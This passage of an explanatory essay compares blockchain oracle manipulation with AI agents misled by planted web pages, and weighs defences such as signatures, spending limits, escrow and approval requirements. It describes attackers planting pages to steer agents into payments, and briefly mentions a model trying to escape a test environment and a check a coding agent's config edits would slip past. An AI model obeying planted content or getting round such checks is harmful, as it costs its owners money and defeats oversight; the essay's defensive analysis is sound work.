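An agent's sources have no stake it can count, so it has to infer whether they are independent. Caldarelli cites a proposal to look for oracle operators whose reports always arrive within the same millisecond or carry identical metadata. An agent could similarly look for pages with the same owner, wording or creation date. These clues catch careless attackers, but they also flag honest sites that reprint one news agency's story. Flagging those sites is useful if the agent treats the copies as one source, but unfair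 if it treats them as fraud. The SearchGEO tests showed that some models miss such coordination, so the agent's operator cannot leave the checking to the model.

Using more models can improve accuracy, but it does not solve the problem. Caldarelli reports an experiment in which several computers each queried a language model and a program combined their answers by similarity and voting. This improved accuracy by up to 17.7%, even when nearly 40% of the computers were malicious or unreliable. But the honest computers were still a majority, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the computers make.

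Aggregation works better if the operator chooses the sources before any question arises. For example, an agent might take the median exchange rate from three named banks, so that an attacker would have to corrupt two of them. In an open web search, an attacker can add sources, much as the attacker at Nostra added a new pool. However, an agent limited to a fixed list cannot answer questions about subjects that the chosen sources don't cover.

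### Is cheap text like a flash loan?

Language models can very cheaply write many convincing pages in different styles. This may make it easier to fake agreement, as flash loans made it easier to manipulate prices. A reader who trusts three matching reviews assumes that few people would bother to invent three reviewers, much as DeFi developers assumed that few people had enough money to distort a market. Banning language models or flash loans would leave the underlying weakness, which is the reliance on these assumptions.

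Easily produced text differs from a flash loan because it does not supply what the attacker lacks. A flash loan provides the money needed to move a price, but an attacker with plenty of text still needs a place in the search results, which is harder to get than the text itself.

Language models reduce the cost of getting pages in front of an agent by the largest proportion on subjects that few people have written about, where the agent also has the least evidence to compare. Suppose writing three pages by hand costs $300 and getting them into the top results costs $2,000. If a language model writes the pages for free, the total falls from $2,300 to $2,000, a saving of only 13%. On an obscure subject, where getting into the results might cost $50, the total would fall from $350 to $50, a saving of 86%.

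A flash loan lasts for one transaction, so even a one-block delay defeats it. Planted pages can mislead any number of agents, at no further cost to the attacker, until people find them and search engines remove them.

Because text is now easy to generate, more people can probably fake agreement among sources, but none of these studies measures how many more have done so. Detecting machine-written text would not help much, because honest publishers also use language models.

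### What a signature can settle

A signature is useful evidence of truth only when the signer knows the truth and still controls the key. False or harmful items can also pass through a genuine process. In May 2026 attackers got their own code into the build process of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and published 84 malicious packages under its identity. The packages carried provenance records, which are signed statements of where software came from. These records named the correct source and build process, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for them. Vishal Agarwal, quoted by ReversingLabs, notes that the packages would have passed an organisation's provenance checks.

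Recording information on a blockchain has the same limit. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, propose using blockchains to record which agent did what and who authorised it. This record would help investigators trace an error through several agents, since one agent's output can become another's evidence or instruction. But the researchers say a blockchain cannot determine whether retrieved information is true.

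Signatures work better for facts that the signer decides. Caldarelli gives the example of a university signing its graduates' certificates. A forger can put a false certificate on a blockchain but cannot add the university's signature. The university could in theory lie, but it is the authority on who graduated, so its signature is sufficient proof for most purposes.

The same distinction can help an AI agent. A shop's signed offer to sell a kettle for $40 is good evidence of the price, because the shop sets it. A signature on the shop's claim that the kettle is the best on the market does not make that claim more likely to be true. Ordinary encrypted web connections already confirm which site a page came from, but an attacker's own site passes that check too.

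Signing data works as a defence for AI agents when they handle account numbers, offers, certificates and messages from known people, provided the agent's software checks the signature outside the model. It does not work for reviews, news or medical advice.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An exposure cap limits a lender's loss whether or not anyone knows that a price is false. A spending limit does the same for an AI agent. If an agent can spend $100 a day and its owner checks the account once a week, the agent can lose at most $700 before the owner notices. That maximum holds whatever an attacker gets the agent to read.

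A spending limit has to cover total spending as well as each payment, because small payments add up. It should also cover the combined spending of all the agents that one person or company runs. If 50 agents each have a limit of $100 a day and all read the same planted page, they can lose $5,000 in a day.

A list of approved recipients is even stricter, because it blocks any payment to an attacker's own account. The attacker might still make the agent overpay a genuine supplier, but the owner can ask an honest supplier for a refund.

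Several developers are building such controls into payment systems for agents. Mao and colleagues' *SoK* describes ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that includes spending limits and lets an owner revoke an agent's authority. Another draft, ERC-8183, holds a payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. Its proposers estimate that agents on one platform had paid one another over $3 million without escrow or verification. That figure is unaudited. Neither standard was widely used in early 2026.

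Escrow helps because it makes a payment reversible for a time, but Mao and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the evaluator. If the evaluator is another AI agent reading the same false material, it may approve the payment for the same reason the first agent made it.

Blockchain wallets need these controls more than most software does. Algithami explains that an ordinary web service can limit a program's access to particular functions, while anyone who holds a wallet's private key controls its assets. An agent that has the key and is told to spend no more than $100 can therefore still spend more. A wallet that is itself a smart contract can enforce the limit by rejecting larger payments.

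A spending limit also avoids the fault behind Aave's losses, because it only blocks payments and never replaces a true value with a false one. Blocking a payment can still be expensive, for instance if it stops an agent from repaying a loan before liquidation, so the owner needs a quick way to approve exceptions. Mao and colleagues describe a similar supervised level of autonomy, in which an agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits and people decide the exceptions.

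### Actions without a number

Many of an agent's actions have no amount to limit. An operator can count emails or deletions, but the count does not measure the harm, because one email can reveal a secret and one deleted file can matter more than a thousand others.

The operator can instead restrict what the agent can do. An agent might be allowed to draft emails but not send them, or to edit a copy of a document but not the original. Software can also require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. These restrictions don't require judging whether the agent's sources are truthful, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and the list will never be complete.

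Limits on actions such as spending money or changing files offer no protection when the answer itself does the harm, as when a chatbot recommends a worthless treatment. They also do not improve decisions that fall within them.

A limit works only if the agent cannot remove or ignore it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier may misjudge what the model is doing, whereas a fixed spending limit only compares two numbers.

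Even an outside check can miss some of the ways an agent can take an action. *YUL* cites an earlier safeguard that examined only a coding agent's installation commands. Coding agents often write a version number directly into a configuration file, which that check would miss. For payments, the safest place to set a limit is the wallet or bank account, because every payment must pass through it.

### Do AI agents need oracles?

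Companies that sell oracle services say that AI agents need them. Chainlink's *Why AI Needs Blockchain Oracles for Secure Automation* argues that oracle networks can supply agents with data that several independent operators have checked, and can combine the answers of several language models. The page is weak evidence for this position because Chainlink would profit if developers agreed, and because it carries a disclaimer that a language model generated or substantially assisted the text, which may contain errors.

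The argument is partly sound, because an agent that needs the price of ether is better off with a feed that compares many markets than with the first web page it finds. Chainlink also describes its data as "cryptographically verified", but this verification shows only that nobody altered the data after the operators signed them.

Critics say that existing oracles supply the wrong kind of data for agents. A lending contract reads one number when it executes a loan, but an agent needs information earlier, while it is deciding whether to act. According to provinggroundxyz's *Five Data Sources. Five Failure Modes. One Agent*, an agent exchanging 10 ETH for a dollar token has to consider the price, market depth, transaction fees, the exchange's safety and the cost of trading on another blockchain. It also needs to know how recent each figure is and how far the sources disagree.

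Measuring how much the price sources disagreed would have helped at Mango Markets, where the three exchanges' prices were far apart, but not at bZx, where both venues gave nearly the same false rate. An agent that treats agreement among its sources as a reason for confidence is vulnerable to anyone who can control all of them.

More context also means more things that can fail. If an agent needs five feeds that are each reliable 99% of the time and fail independently, all five are reliable at once about 95% of the time. The agent then needs a rule for what to do when a feed is missing, and the safest rule is usually to wait.

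Caldarelli asks the reverse question of whether AI can solve the oracle problem for blockchains. He answers "clearly no", though he thinks it can help. A model can flag unusual prices or extract facts from company announcements. He describes one prototype that learned which reports to trust. It detected fraud with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for a conventional oracle, and wrongly rejected good data 4% of the time, compared with the conventional oracle's 12%.

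Chainlink's researchers built a system around GPT-4 to settle bets on real events, and it was right in about 89% of 1,660 cases. The roughly 180 wrong answers are too many for a contract that pays out automatically. Newer models would probably do better, but Caldarelli's main argument would still apply, because even a model that understands a false document perfectly will report false information.

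AI can still be useful as an oracle, even though this argument rules out certainty. People find courts and newspapers worth using, although both rely on evidence that they cannot fully verify. Whether to use an AI model depends on whether its errors do less harm than those of the alternatives, counting errors that an attacker causes on purpose.

A large language model is too expensive and too unpredictable to run on a blockchain, so it runs elsewhere, and another oracle has to deliver its answer to the contract. The contract's users then have to trust the model, its sources and whoever delivers the answer.
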